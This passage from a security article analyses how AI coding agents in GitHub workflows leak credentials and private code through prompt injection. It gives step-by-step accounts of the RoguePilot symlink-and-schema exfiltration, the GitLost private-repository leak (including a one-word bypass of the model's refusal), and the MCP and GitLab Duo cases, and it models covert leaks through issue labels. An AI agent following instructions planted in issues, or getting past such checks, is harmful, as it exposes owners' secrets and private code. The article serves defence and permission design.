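A firewall has a similar problem, because a runner must reach GitHub to work. GitHub's list of required addresses also includes an entire Microsoft cloud storage domain, which runners use for logs and other job files. Other Microsoft customers rent storage under the same domain, so a firewall that allows the whole domain may give data a second route out of the runner.

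Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's March security roadmap for Actions included a firewall for outgoing traffic and narrower access to secrets. The firewall would stop an agent from sending a key straight to an attacker's server. That has some value even if the agent can still reach GitHub, because a key leaked in a comment or commit leaves evidence that maintainers can find, though the owner still has to revoke the key.

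### RoguePilot and the developer's editor

An agent can expose credentials in the same way when a developer is present. GitHub Codespaces lets developers edit code in a temporary cloud environment with the Copilot assistant built in. A developer can open a codespace directly from an issue, and Copilot used to receive the issue's description as its first prompt. In February 2026, Orca Security showed that a stranger could take over a repository by writing an issue that exploited this feature, an attack it named RoguePilot.

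The codespace held a GITHUB_TOKEN, usually with read and write access to the repository. The token was in the environment and also in a shared file outside the project's folder. Copilot's file tools were supposed to work only inside that folder. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker prepares a pull request containing a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. This one points to the file that holds the token.
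2. The attacker opens an issue with hidden instructions and waits for a developer to open a codespace from it.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and fetches the pull request, which puts the link inside the project's folder.
4. Copilot opens the link. The folder check accepts the request because the link is in the right place, and the tool returns the contents of the file outside.
5. Copilot creates a settings file that names a web address for its schema, a description of the file's format. The address includes the token.
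6. The editor automatically requests the schema from that address, which delivers the token to the attacker's server.

Three boundaries failed here. GitHub passed a stranger's text to the assistant as though the developer had typed it. The folder check examined the link's location but not the file it pointed to. The editor itself sent the network request, rather than the developer or the agent's tools, so limiting Copilot's web access would not have stopped it.

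The automatic request was a known risk. Orca's researcher had earlier reported the same technique in Cursor, another code editor, which responded by turning the feature off by default. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched RoguePilot after Orca's disclosure.

The developer had to open the codespace, but the hidden instructions then ran without any further decision by the developer. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the same general danger in VS Code, the editor that Codespaces uses, where planted text can expose tokens or run code without the user's explicit consent.

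### Removing tools or removing secrets

Several of the fixes blocked one command or a few files and left the credentials in place. Guan argues instead for an allowlist of the tools, secrets and network addresses that a task needs. The triage bot needs to read the issue, search the project's code, apply labels and post a reply, but it doesn't need a shell. If its code search can't follow links out of the project's folder, and the checkout step hasn't saved a token there, the bot can't reach most of the places in the earlier table.

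Microsoft recommends what it calls the Agents Rule of Two. An AI workflow should never combine all three of these: untrusted input, tool access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than Willison's "lethal trifecta" because it covers changing things as well as sending data out. A public triage bot has to read strangers' issues and post replies, so under this rule its tools must not have access to any secret.

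Dependabot is a precedent from ordinary automation. It also handles material from outsiders, since it has to examine new versions of other people's libraries. According to adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, GitHub runs that work in an isolated environment without access to the repository's secrets. A malicious library might still interfere with the update, but there would be no repository secrets for it to steal.

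An agent is harder to isolate completely because it calls the model throughout its run, and each call requires a key. Developers can still follow the rule by keeping the key in a process separate from the tools, such as a proxy outside the agent's container that adds the key to each request. An attacker who gains control of the agent could then still run up the model bill during that run, but could not steal the key and use it elsewhere.

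## Scoping, expiry and rotation of secrets

If someone steals a secret from an agent's run, the damage depends on the secret's scope (the repositories and actions it covers) and on how long it keeps working. Owners of ordinary automation limit that time by using short-lived tokens where they can and replacing other secrets regularly. Both practices still help when a thief copies an agent's secret to use later, but they do almost nothing if a stranger's text leads the agent to misuse the secret during the run.

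### How long each credential lasts

| Credential | Lifetime | Who can cancel it early |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | No limit unless its owner sets one | Its owner, or anyone who has a copy |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no limit if its owner chooses | Its owner, or anyone who has a copy |
| Deploy key | No limit | A repository administrator |
| User access token of a GitHub App | Eight hours by default | The user, or anyone who has a copy |
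| Installation token | One hour | The app's owner, or the account that installed the app, by uninstalling it |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Until its job ends | Nobody |
| Private key of a GitHub App | No limit | The app's owner |

The table follows GitHub's reference list of credentials, except for the private key, which GitHub covers separately. The table includes "Anyone who has a copy" because GitHub runs a revocation service that accepts leaked tokens without requiring reporters to identify themselves. A researcher who finds someone else's personal access token can revoke it at once. The service does not accept installation tokens.

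GITHUB_TOKEN can outlast an ordinary installation token because GitHub refreshes it while the job runs. GitHub limits it to six hours on its own runners and 24 hours on runners that the project hosts. During an incident, an owner can disable GitHub Actions to stop new tokens, but cannot revoke one that a running job already has.

The private key needs the most protection because anyone who steals it can request a new installation token whenever the old one expires, until the app's owner deletes the key. GitHub recommends storing the key in a key vault, a service that signs requests without revealing the key. Any program with permission to use the vault can still obtain tokens, so the agent's job should not have that permission.

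### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Expiry automatically stops a credential from working, even if nobody has noticed a theft. Rotation means that the owner creates a new credential, moves the software to it and retires the old one. Revocation cancels a credential immediately, usually because someone suspects a leak.

A key rotation is easy to leave unfinished. GitHub lets an app have up to 25 private keys at once, so that its owner can switch keys without interrupting the service. The old key keeps working until someone deletes it, so creating a new key doesn't stop a thief who has the old one.

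Revocation requires someone to notice the leak and cancel the right credential, which Cline's maintainers failed to do in February. People also confuse deleting a secret with revoking it. In November 2025, the security company Flare scanned Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, and found more than 10,000 packages with exposed secrets. According to Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets*, about a quarter of developers removed a leaked secret within two days, but 75% never revoked or replaced the underlying key.

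GitHub itself revokes some leaked tokens, and its *Token expiration and revocation* describes this for tokens pushed to a public repository or a public gist (a shared snippet of text). An owner shouldn't count on GitHub to revoke a token that a bot posts in a comment.

GitHub's emergency tools for large companies also don't cover most bots. They can block or delete many users' credentials at once, but they don't affect installation tokens, deploy keys or GITHUB_TOKEN. An organisation that runs bots therefore needs its own list of installed apps and deploy keys. It could cut off the triage bot by uninstalling the app, which deactivates all the app's installation tokens.

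### The arithmetic of a stolen secret

Suppose an owner replaces a secret at regular intervals of length *T* and revokes the old one each time. If a theft is equally likely at any moment in the interval, the stolen secret's remaining life is spread evenly between zero and *T*, so on average it is

*T* / 2.

A secret on a 90-day rotation stays valid for an average of 45 days after it is stolen, and a one-hour token for an average of 30 minutes. This difference matters a great deal if the thief can't use the secret right away, for example because it sits in a log that nobody reads until the next day.

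The 30-minute figure is too low for an agent, because the software usually requests the token just before the run. A token stolen at a random point in a six-minute run has 57 minutes left on average.

An attacker may need only one of those minutes. If the misuse takes time *d*, a secret stolen at a random moment lasts long enough with probability

1 − *d* / *T*.

If a misuse takes one minute, the attacker's chance of success is 98.3% with the one-hour token and more than 99.99% with the 90-day secret. The token's lifetime is 2,160 times shorter, but this lowers the attacker's chance by less than two percentage points.

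A short expiry time doesn't help if the agent misuses the token during its own run. The token has to stay valid while the agent does its normal work, and posting a private file takes no longer than posting a helpful reply, so an expiry time short enough to prevent the leak would also prevent the reply. A stranger can also open another issue, which starts another run with a fresh token.

| Measure | Thief copies the secret and uses it later | Agent misuses the secret during its run |
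|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Shortens the time available | No effect |
| Regular rotation | Shortens the time available | No effect |
| Revocation | Works once someone notices | Usually too late |
| Narrow scope | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

If the owner can make only one improvement to the triage bot, cutting its token's access from 40 repositories to one is therefore better than cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes.

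### The tj-actions compromise

The attack on tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 shows the damage a long-lived token can do. The attacker had a personal access token that belonged to the project's bot account and gave write access to its repository. According to Chainguard (2026), which sells secured software components, the attacker then redirected the project's version tags to a malicious commit.

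A tag is a movable label for a version of the code. Workflows that referred to the component by its tag fetched the attacker's code on their next run, even though nothing in their own repositories had changed. That code printed the runner's secrets into the workflow logs.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to an earlier theft. In December 2024, the attacker stole a personal access token that a maintainer of another project, SpotBugs, had added to a workflow in late November. The attacker first used the token in March, then stole more tokens from one project after another until reaching tj-actions. If the first token had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working by the end of February. An attacker who knew the deadline might have moved faster, but would have had less time to prepare.

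The estimate of 23,000 affected repositories is better read as the number that used the component, since only those whose workflows ran the malicious version could leak secrets. A GITHUB_TOKEN leaked in a log expired when its job ended, but a cloud key or publishing token could remain valid for months.

The attacker stole credentials and used them later, and a short credential lifetime helps against that kind of attack. The attack did not use a language model, but expiry would have been equally useful if an agent had been involved.

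### Federated login

Many workflows need to log in to a service outside GitHub, such as a cloud provider or a package registry, the site from which users download a published package. The traditional method is to store a long-lived key for that service as a secret. Federated login replaces the stored key with a signed statement from GitHub about the job. It works as follows:

1. The owner sets a rule at the outside service, for example to trust jobs from a certain repository, branch and workflow.
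2. The job asks GitHub for a statement of its identity. GitHub allows this only if the job has the id-token permission.
3. GitHub returns a signed statement that names the repository, the branch, the workflow and the service it is meant for. The statement expires within minutes.
4. The job sends the statement to the outside service, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the details with the owner's rule.
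5. If they match, the service issues a short-lived credential, and the job uses it to upload files or publish a package.

With federated login, the project has no permanent key to leak or rotate. If the SpotBugs workflow had needed only a cloud login, for example, federated login would have left no long-lived key for the attacker to keep until March.

The rule has to identify the project reliably. If it contains only a name, someone who registers that name after its owner abandons it could match the rule. A list of trusted bot names has the same weakness. In 2026, GitHub announced a new format for the field that identifies the job. The new format combines the name with an ID that never changes.

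Federated login does not protect against misuse of an agent whose own job has the id-token permission. A stranger's text can make such an agent a confused deputy again. If the agent's tools can make the necessary requests, it can ask for the statement and exchange it for a credential. GitHub's signature will be genuine and every detail correct, because the job does belong to that repository and workflow. The statement has no field for whose text influenced the agent.

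A loose rule makes this worse. Suppose the organisation publishes packages from the main branch of a public repository, and the registry trusts any job from that branch. The triage workflow also runs on the main branch when someone opens an issue. If that workflow has the id-token permission, the triage agent could obtain a credential to publish packages, although its GITHUB_TOKEN can only read code and write issues.

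The owner can prevent this by leaving id-token out of the agent's permissions block and naming the exact publishing workflow in the registry's rule. Either measure would stop the triage agent in this example, but both are worth using because a different person may control each one.

The exchange should also take place in a different job from the agent. Aembit (2026), a company that manages credentials for software, described a component that performs the exchange and makes the resulting cloud or database credentials available to the workflow's later steps. This suits a fixed script, but an agent in one of those steps can use the credentials without requesting a statement itself.

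### Secrets in an agent's settings file

A rotation plan usually covers the secrets an organisation knows about, such as those in GitHub's settings or a cloud vault. Agents can copy secrets to places the plan doesn't cover, even without an attack. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported this problem with Claude Code on developers' own machines.

Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, it saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. The rule sometimes contains the exact command, including any password or key in it. Developers pushed many of these files to public repositories along with their code.

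Apiiro's most widely repeated figure, 2,539 secrets, covers this file, older versions of it, a settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved conversations with agents, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. A few days later, the security company GitGuardian published a larger count that covered a longer period. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) compares the two counts.

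| Count | What it covers | Distinct secrets | Confirmed as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, settings file only | Copies public on 1–3 November 2026 | 1,379 | Not tested |
| Apiiro, all sources | Also older versions, shared settings and saved conversations | 2,539 | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Uploads to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 | 5,343 when detected |

Apiiro examined 104,185 public settings files and found secrets in about 1% of them. The secrets were often powerful, including 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers. Apiiro did not test them, but one organisation it warned confirmed that its key still worked.

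Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to a list of files that Git, the version control software, should ignore. The list is stored only on the developer's machine, so it doesn't protect the file if someone clones the project onto another computer. It also has no effect if Git was already tracking the file.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that because of this protection, people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in. But GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* also reports that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file.

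A more resistant model wouldn't solve this. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current Claude models and attributed it to the software around them. Monthly leaks in GitGuardian's data fell 92%, from 12,535 in April to 959 in October, but GitGuardian does not know why.

Scanners catch only some of these secrets. Two popular scanners together missed 215 of the 1,122 files in which Apiiro found a secret. These secrets were in plain text, unlike the encoded credentials in Guan's attacks, but a database password typed into a command may be an ordinary word, with no distinctive prefix or length for a scanner to recognise.

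Rotation works against copies in unknown places if the owner revokes the old secret, because every copy then stops working at once. But the owner may not know there is a reason to rotate. The new secret may also end up in the same file. This happens when the saved command fails, the developer approves it again with the new password, and Claude Code saves the new command too.

Deleting the file from the project leaves other copies in place. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single package on Docker Hub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports an April scan of about 46,500 published packages, of which 428 included the settings file. Thirty-three of those files contained live credentials.

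Platform rules can stop the upload whether a person or an agent makes it. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the file to each project's ignore list and rejecting any push that adds a file with that name. The push rule does not check changes to a file already in the project, so the owner has to remove existing copies first.

*The New .env*, a study of keys in agent instruction files by the security company Radware, found that a person, rather than an agent, had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten cases. Such a key is in the agent's context from the start, so a stranger's text could lead the agent to reveal it without using a file-reading tool or a shell.

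### GitHub's 2026 security roadmap

In March 2026, GitHub published a plan to make Actions safer, with target dates for each part. Several parts concern how workflows receive and use secrets.

| Planned control | Target | Release by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and which events may start workflows | Preview, June to September | Preview in June |
| Lockfiles for workflow components | Preview, June to September | Preview in October |
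| Scoped secrets | Preview, June to September | Unconfirmed |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | Full release, June to September | Unconfirmed |
| Live record of workflow activity | Preview, June to September | Unconfirmed |
| Firewall for GitHub-hosted runners | Preview, September to December | Unconfirmed |

GitHub's upcoming block on pull_request_target is based on the rules on actors and events. The lockfiles address the method used in the tj-actions attack by recording the exact commit of each component, so a workflow keeps running the same code if an attacker moves a tag. As GitHub (2026) points out, this doesn't establish that the recorded code is safe, so the owner still has to review it.

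In October, GitHub (2026) previewed a package firewall for companies on its Enterprise Cloud plan. It checks the packages that runners and coding agents download for signs of malicious activity. The runner firewall in GitHub's roadmap is a separate feature that would control all of a runner's outgoing connections. It would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with administrator rights on the runner could not switch it off.

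In November, GitHub (2026) extended secret scanning to workflow logs, also as a preview. The scan would alert an owner to some leaks like those in the tj-actions attack, but only after the run has finished. It therefore helps the owner revoke a secret sooner but does not prevent the leak.

Scoped secrets would be more useful to an owner who runs agents. At the time of the roadmap, GitHub tied secrets to a repository or an organisation. The new design would let an owner tie a secret to a particular branch, environment or workflow, and a modified workflow would not receive it. The organisation could then give the triage app's private key only to the workflow that requests tokens, so a mistake in the agent's workflow file could no longer expose the key.

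GitHub plans to create a separate permission for managing a repository's secrets, which only administrators and people with a dedicated role would have. Write access would no longer include it. An owner also needs scoped secrets, because someone who can't manage a secret may still be able to edit a workflow that uses it.

GitGuardian's review of the roadmap notes that neither change would remove secrets that developers or agents have already copied elsewhere. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such copies, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but its own count of Claude Code's settings files supports it. The company also suggests planting decoy credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries to use them. A decoy on the triage bot's runner could reveal that a stranger had led the agent to leak credentials, but not that the agent had misused its real token.

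## Misuse of permissions the bot legitimately holds

An attacker who can steer a bot can misuse its permissions without stealing its token. The bot already has permission to read files and post replies, and a stranger's text may lead it to do either on the stranger's behalf. GitHub allows the request because it is valid and comes from the right app. Least privilege limits what the bot can do, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from directing the actions that remain permitted.

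### Who decides

A rule-based bot uses only the permissions its code calls for. For example, the token of a bot that closes stale issues probably also allows it to edit other people's issues, but no comment can make the bot do so, because its code never edits issues. The unused permission matters mainly if someone steals the token or changes the code. If an agent holds the same token, a sentence in an issue may be enough to make it edit other people's issues.

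The case for treating agents differently rests on four premises:

1. The model chooses the agent's actions on the basis of all the text in its context.
2. People without write access can put text in that context.
3. Some wording will lead the model to follow such text, and an attacker can keep trying until they find it.
4. The platform checks whether the token permits a request, but not whose text led to the request.

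If all four hold, an owner should assume that anyone who can write to an agent's context can direct the agent's use of all its permissions. GitGuardian (2026) reviewed three incidents and reached much the same conclusion, that whoever influences an agent's instructions can use its permissions without having the credential.

The first, second and fourth premises describe how agents and platforms work, although an owner can weaken the second by filtering out strangers' text. The third is open to dispute because current models usually refuse. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

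1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the 139th attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, and success rates vary widely between scenarios, so the first success against a particular bot might come on the fifth attempt or never.

The assumption is therefore a rule for granting permissions, and it will be too pessimistic for some bots. An owner who has tested a bot thoroughly may reasonably rely on the model where a mistake is easy to correct, though the tests cover only the wordings someone tried.

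### GitLost

The security company Noma demonstrated this kind of misuse on 6 July 2026 with an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which was then in preview. In that system, the agent proposes writes and a separate job carries them out. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue led an agent to publish a file from a private repository. Noma used its own repositories for the test.

The workflow seemed tightly limited. When someone assigned an issue, it read the title and body and replied in a comment. *GitLost*, mcp.directory's analysis of the published workflow file, lists read access to the code, issues and pull requests in the workflow's own repository, and write access only for comments. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could reach the private repository only because the researchers had added a separate token with a broader scope. Its GitHub tools could use that token only for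 reading.

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository, written as a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting.
2. Someone assigns the issue, which starts the workflow.
3. The agent reads a list of ordinary-looking items. One asks what a file in the public repository contains, and the next asks about the same file in a private repository.
4. The agent fetches both files with its GitHub tools.
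5. The agent drafts a reply that answers every item, and the workflow posts it as a public comment.

The private file held only a line of test text, so Noma exposed nothing of value, but the agent could have fetched any other file in that repository the same way.

Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, which is true where an organisation routinely assigns new issues. GitHub doesn't let a stranger assign an issue, so the attack depends on a maintainer or an automation doing it. Levi writes that an automation assigned the issue in the test, while mcp.directory writes that the researchers did. Either way, a check on the actor would have approved the run, because whoever assigned the issue hadn't written it. Levi also reports that the attack worked with other triggering events.

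According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model initially refused the planted request when it stood alone. Levi tried variations and found that adding a single linking word in front of the request was enough to get past the safeguards, apparently because it made the request look like part of a task already under way. Levi gives neither the number of variations nor the success rate of the one that worked, so the test gives little indication of how often such an attack would succeed.

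Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. Levi describes a model that reworked its answer instead of refusing. mcp.directory attributes the failure to a separate job that scans proposed comments for threats. Either way, the safeguard depended on a judgement about text, and new wording changed that judgement. The permission checks all worked, since the token allowed the read and the workflow allowed the comment.

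### A platform flaw or an over-broad token

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning owners about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub issued no code fix or CVE entry at the time. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note or responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, reports that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards.

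Several developers objected to the word "vulnerability" in comments on the test issue, according to mcp.directory, which quotes them. The researchers had created a token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an agent that answers the public. GitHub's documentation already told owners to limit access to the repositories a workflow needs. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, compared the set-up to an ordinary job that runs strangers' pull requests with access to secrets, and blamed the owner in both cases.

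According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* documentation, the agent's GitHub tools can by default read only the workflow's own repository and public ones. To let them read another private repository, the owner has to add a personal access token or a GitHub App. A separate setting limits which repositories the tools may use, but if the owner leaves it out, the tools can use everything the added token covers. An owner who leaves it out and reuses an organisation-wide token so the agent can read one private library therefore gives the agent access to every private repository in the organisation. GitHub warns elsewhere that the wrong type of token can grant much broader access than its owner intended.

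mcp.directory replies to the critics that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar set-up. It guesses that more do than have checked, but offers no count. GitLost therefore shows that the combination is dangerous without showing how common it is.

The owner's choice of token was the direct cause, and a token limited to one repository would have stopped the attack regardless of the issue's content, but that doesn't absolve the platform. Owners also caused the compromises involving strangers' pull requests by writing unsafe workflows, and so many made this mistake that GitHub eventually decided to block the risky event by default. A platform can similarly detect when a run that began with a public issue reads a private repository. mcp.directory recommends that owners log such reads and set an alert for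 them.

GitHub has since added protection of this kind. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) cites technical coverage of the October release that describes isolated "enclaves" designed to prevent leaks in multi-repository workflows. Published tests of the enclaves against an attack like GitLost would show how much they help.

Levi described the general problem to SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from.

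### Two agents with their users' own permissions

Another Hacker News commenter, also quoted by mcp.directory, proposed after GitLost that an agent should never have permissions its user lacks. This rule would have stopped Noma's attack if "user" means the stranger who wrote the issue. Two cases from May 2025 show what can happen when the user is a developer but the agent reads text written by a stranger.

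Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company Invariant Labs, attacked an assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server, as Willison describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools, and GitHub's server offers tools for reading issues and submitting pull requests. The researchers filed an issue asking for more recognition for the project's author in a public repository. When the developer asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it read this one, gathered personal details from the developer's private repositories and put them in a public pull request.

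The assistant had only permissions that the developer also had. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advises developers to give an assistant access only to the repositories it needs for the current task, rather than to every repository they can access themselves.

The second case involved GitLab Duo, GitLab's built-in assistant. The security company Legit Security hid instructions in text such as merge request descriptions and comments, which Duo would read when a developer asked it a question. Duo had the developer's access to private projects, and it followed the instructions by putting private code into the URL of an image in its answer. When the developer's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server. GitLab fixed this by stopping Duo's answers from loading such content from outside sites.

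| Case | Permissions the agent used | What it read | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost | A token added by the workflow's owner | A private repository of the same owner | A public comment |
| GitHub MCP server | The developer's own token | The developer's private repositories | A public pull request |
| GitLab Duo | The access of the developer who asked | Private code open to that developer | The address of an image |

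Duo could leak data without permission to post publicly. It could only write answers to a developer who was allowed to read the code, so nobody reviewing its permissions would have seen how the data could get out. An owner therefore has to check what else happens to the agent's text after it appears on someone's screen.

### Leak paths

An owner can check a set-up for this kind of leak by listing the sources the agent can read and the places its output can appear. Each pair of a source and an output is one leak path if at least one person can see the output but has no right to read the source.

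The triage bot can read 35 private repositories and post in five public ones. Anyone can see the public posts, so every pairing counts:

35 × 5 = 175 leak paths.

| The agent's access | Private sources | Public outputs | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 repositories and posts in any public one | 35 | 5 | 175 |
| Reads all 40 and posts only on the issue that started the run | 35 | 1 | 35 in each run |
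| Reads one private library and posts in any public repository | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Reads and posts only in the public repository where the issue appeared | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row offers less protection than it appears to, because a stranger can choose which of the five repositories to open an issue in. All 175 paths therefore remain available across different runs. With the access in the last row, an injected instruction can still cause a false or insulting reply, but it can't reveal private code as long as the agent can't reach any secrets on the runner.

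The table covers only leaks to the public. The triage bot can also write issues in all 35 private repositories, and colleagues may not all have the same access. If a different team owned each repository and could read no other, a reply in any of them could expose code from the other 34. That would add 35 × 34 = 1,190 paths. Only colleagues could read those replies. Removing the bot's permission to write in private repositories would close all of these paths.

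Listing every output is harder than listing every source. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that a GitHub App's credentials don't stop it from using public repositories outside its installation. An agent that holds the App's token directly might therefore open an issue in an attacker's public repository. Some personal access tokens also allow their holder to create a new public repository. The figure of 175 is right only if the agent's tools restrict it to the organisation's repositories. Cutting sources is therefore safer than cutting outputs, since a repository the agent can't read won't leak through an output the owner forgot.

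The number of paths doesn't measure how much data each can carry or how valuable that data is. Noma needed only one path. A public comment can hold whole files, so cutting 175 paths to five helps mainly by limiting which repositories are at risk.

### A bot that can only apply labels

Suppose the organisation takes away the triage bot's ability to reply and lets it apply only labels. The software around the agent accepts at most three labels for each issue, from a fixed list of 16, and rejects everything else. Counting the choice of no label at all, the number of possible outputs is

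1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697.

The terms are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one, two and three labels. An output with 697 equally available values can carry log₂ 697, or about 9.4, bits of information.

If the agent can still read private code, a stranger could get it to leak that code through issue labels, with each combination of labels standing for a different value. Copying a 1,000-byte file would take about 850 issues, which maintainers would surely notice. But an attacker may want only a short answer, such as whether a private library still contains a certain flaw, and a single label can convey that.

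The order of the labels can also carry information. An issue's history shows when each label was added, so if the agent adds them one at a time in an order it chooses, there are 3,617 possible outputs (about 11.8 bits) instead of 697. The owner can remove this extra capacity by having the software sort the labels before applying them. Neither calculation matters if the agent has no access to private sources, because it then has nothing confidential to send.

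The bot can still mislabel issues. Suppose one of the 16 labels marks security reports, and someone reports a serious flaw. Of the 697 outputs that the software accepts, 576 leave that label out. All 576 pass the permission check and the three-label limit, because neither depends on what the issue is about. An attacker who already knows of the flaw might want the report to go unnoticed for a few more days, and may be able to get the bot to omit the label by commenting on the issue before the bot reads it.

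Digital Magazin's *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026) describes a July preview of a GitHub feature in which an agent rates its confidence in each supported change to an issue as high, medium or low and gives a reason. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the rest for a person to approve. This should catch some honest mistakes, but it is much weaker against an injection, because the untrusted text that leads the agent to choose the wrong label may also lead it to report high confidence. An owner who expects hostile issues could instead require approval based on what a change does, for example whenever the bot tries to close an issue or remove a security label.

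Mislabelling does more harm when other software acts on the labels, since the bot then indirectly controls that software as well.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules have become popular for deciding which permissions an agent may combine. One is Willison's advice to avoid the "lethal trifecta" altogether, meaning the combination of private data, untrusted content and outward communication. He applied the idea to the GitHub MCP server in May 2025 and set it out in full in an essay in June. He warned there that users may create this combination without noticing, by connecting tools from different makers that are each harmless alone. He was also unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

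Meta published the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, and Microsoft later recommended it for workflows. Meta labelled the three properties A (processing untrustworthy input), B (having access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (being able to change things or communicate externally).

The limit of two applies to a single session, and Meta meant it to hold until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with an empty context, so a stranger's text from the previous session can no longer steer the agent unless the software saves and reloads it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

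| Version of the triage bot | A | B | C | What a stranger's text could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 40 repositories, replies in public | Yes | Yes | Yes | A leak of private code |
| Reads all 40, reports only to maintainers | Yes | Yes | No | False reports to maintainers |
| Reads one public repository, replies and labels | Yes | No | Yes | Misleading replies, wrong labels |
| Reads one public repository, only labels | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong labels |

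As the last column shows, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, which is the main objection to both rules. Willison raised it soon after Meta published the Rule of Two. Meta's diagram had labeled the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things "safe", and he pointed out that this combination can cause damage without any private data. One of the rule's authors replied that property B covers any system that matters for security, even if its contents are public. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

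That reply makes the rule sounder but harder to apply, because whether a public project's issue tracker is a sensitive system depends on how the project uses it. If maintainers rely on labels to find security reports, it probably is, and then even the label-only version of the triage bot has all three properties.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. On Hacker News, rafaelmn objected to the claim that an agent can safely have both private data and a way to send it out as long as no attacker can write to the agent. A model may misuse a tool by mistake and send private data to the wrong place. Neither rule addresses such mistakes, although the same narrow permissions limit the damage.

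The rules can also be too strict. Suppose an agent reads issues in one private repository, where an outside contractor can write, and replies in the same repository. It has all three of Meta's properties. But if it can read nothing else and post nowhere else, there is no leak path, because everyone who can see its replies can already read its sources. Counting paths measures confidentiality more exactly because it accounts for who can read each output. It does not cover false replies or damaged code, which an owner applying the Rule of Two would at least consider under property C.

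A more practical objection is that many useful bots need all three properties. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview of Agentic Workflows in June, it quoted a customer at Carvana, a used-car retailer, who valued the system for "changes that span multiple repositories". An owner who follows the rules strictly gives up some of that value, and how much depends on which property the bot can do without.

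A coding agent can often do without property A. It can work from maintainers' instructions without reading strangers' comments, since it needs wide access to code more than it needs the public's opinions. The triage bot can't give up A, because its job is to handle strangers' issues, and it would be of little use if it could neither label issues nor reply to them. It can give up property B instead, though its replies to some issues will be less helpful.

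For those issues, the organisation could use the supervision that Meta allows. If the answer seemed to be in a private library, a maintainer could start a second run that can read that library, and would have to approve the reply before it was posted publicly. The maintainer would easily spot a pasted file but might miss a single confidential detail in an otherwise helpful answer, so the approver should be someone who knows the library.

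## How a bot's output reaches more privileged jobs

A bot that can only apply labels or post comments can still influence a job that publishes packages, if that job acts on something the bot produced. A later script may take the bot's answer as input, or a release job may load files that the bot's job saved. The bot's label may start another workflow, and a second bot may approve the first bot's pull request.

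### Two patterns of injection

Wang and colleagues use the term Agentic Workflow Injection for the general flaw in which text from a stranger's issue, pull request or comment enters a model's prompt and changes what the workflow does with its permissions. In their prompt-to-agent pattern, the text steers an agent that acts through its own tools. In their prompt-to-script pattern, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. The model needs no tools in the second pattern, so components that only return text are exposed too.

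OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex, which anyone can start by opening an issue, contains both patterns:

1. GitHub copies the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, next to the request to choose labels.
2. The agent reads the prompt and returns a list of labels. Here the stranger's text may also lead it to misuse its tools (prompt-to-agent).
3. The job passes the list to a second job, which has permission to edit issues.
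4. A script in the second job applies each label on the list (prompt-to-script).

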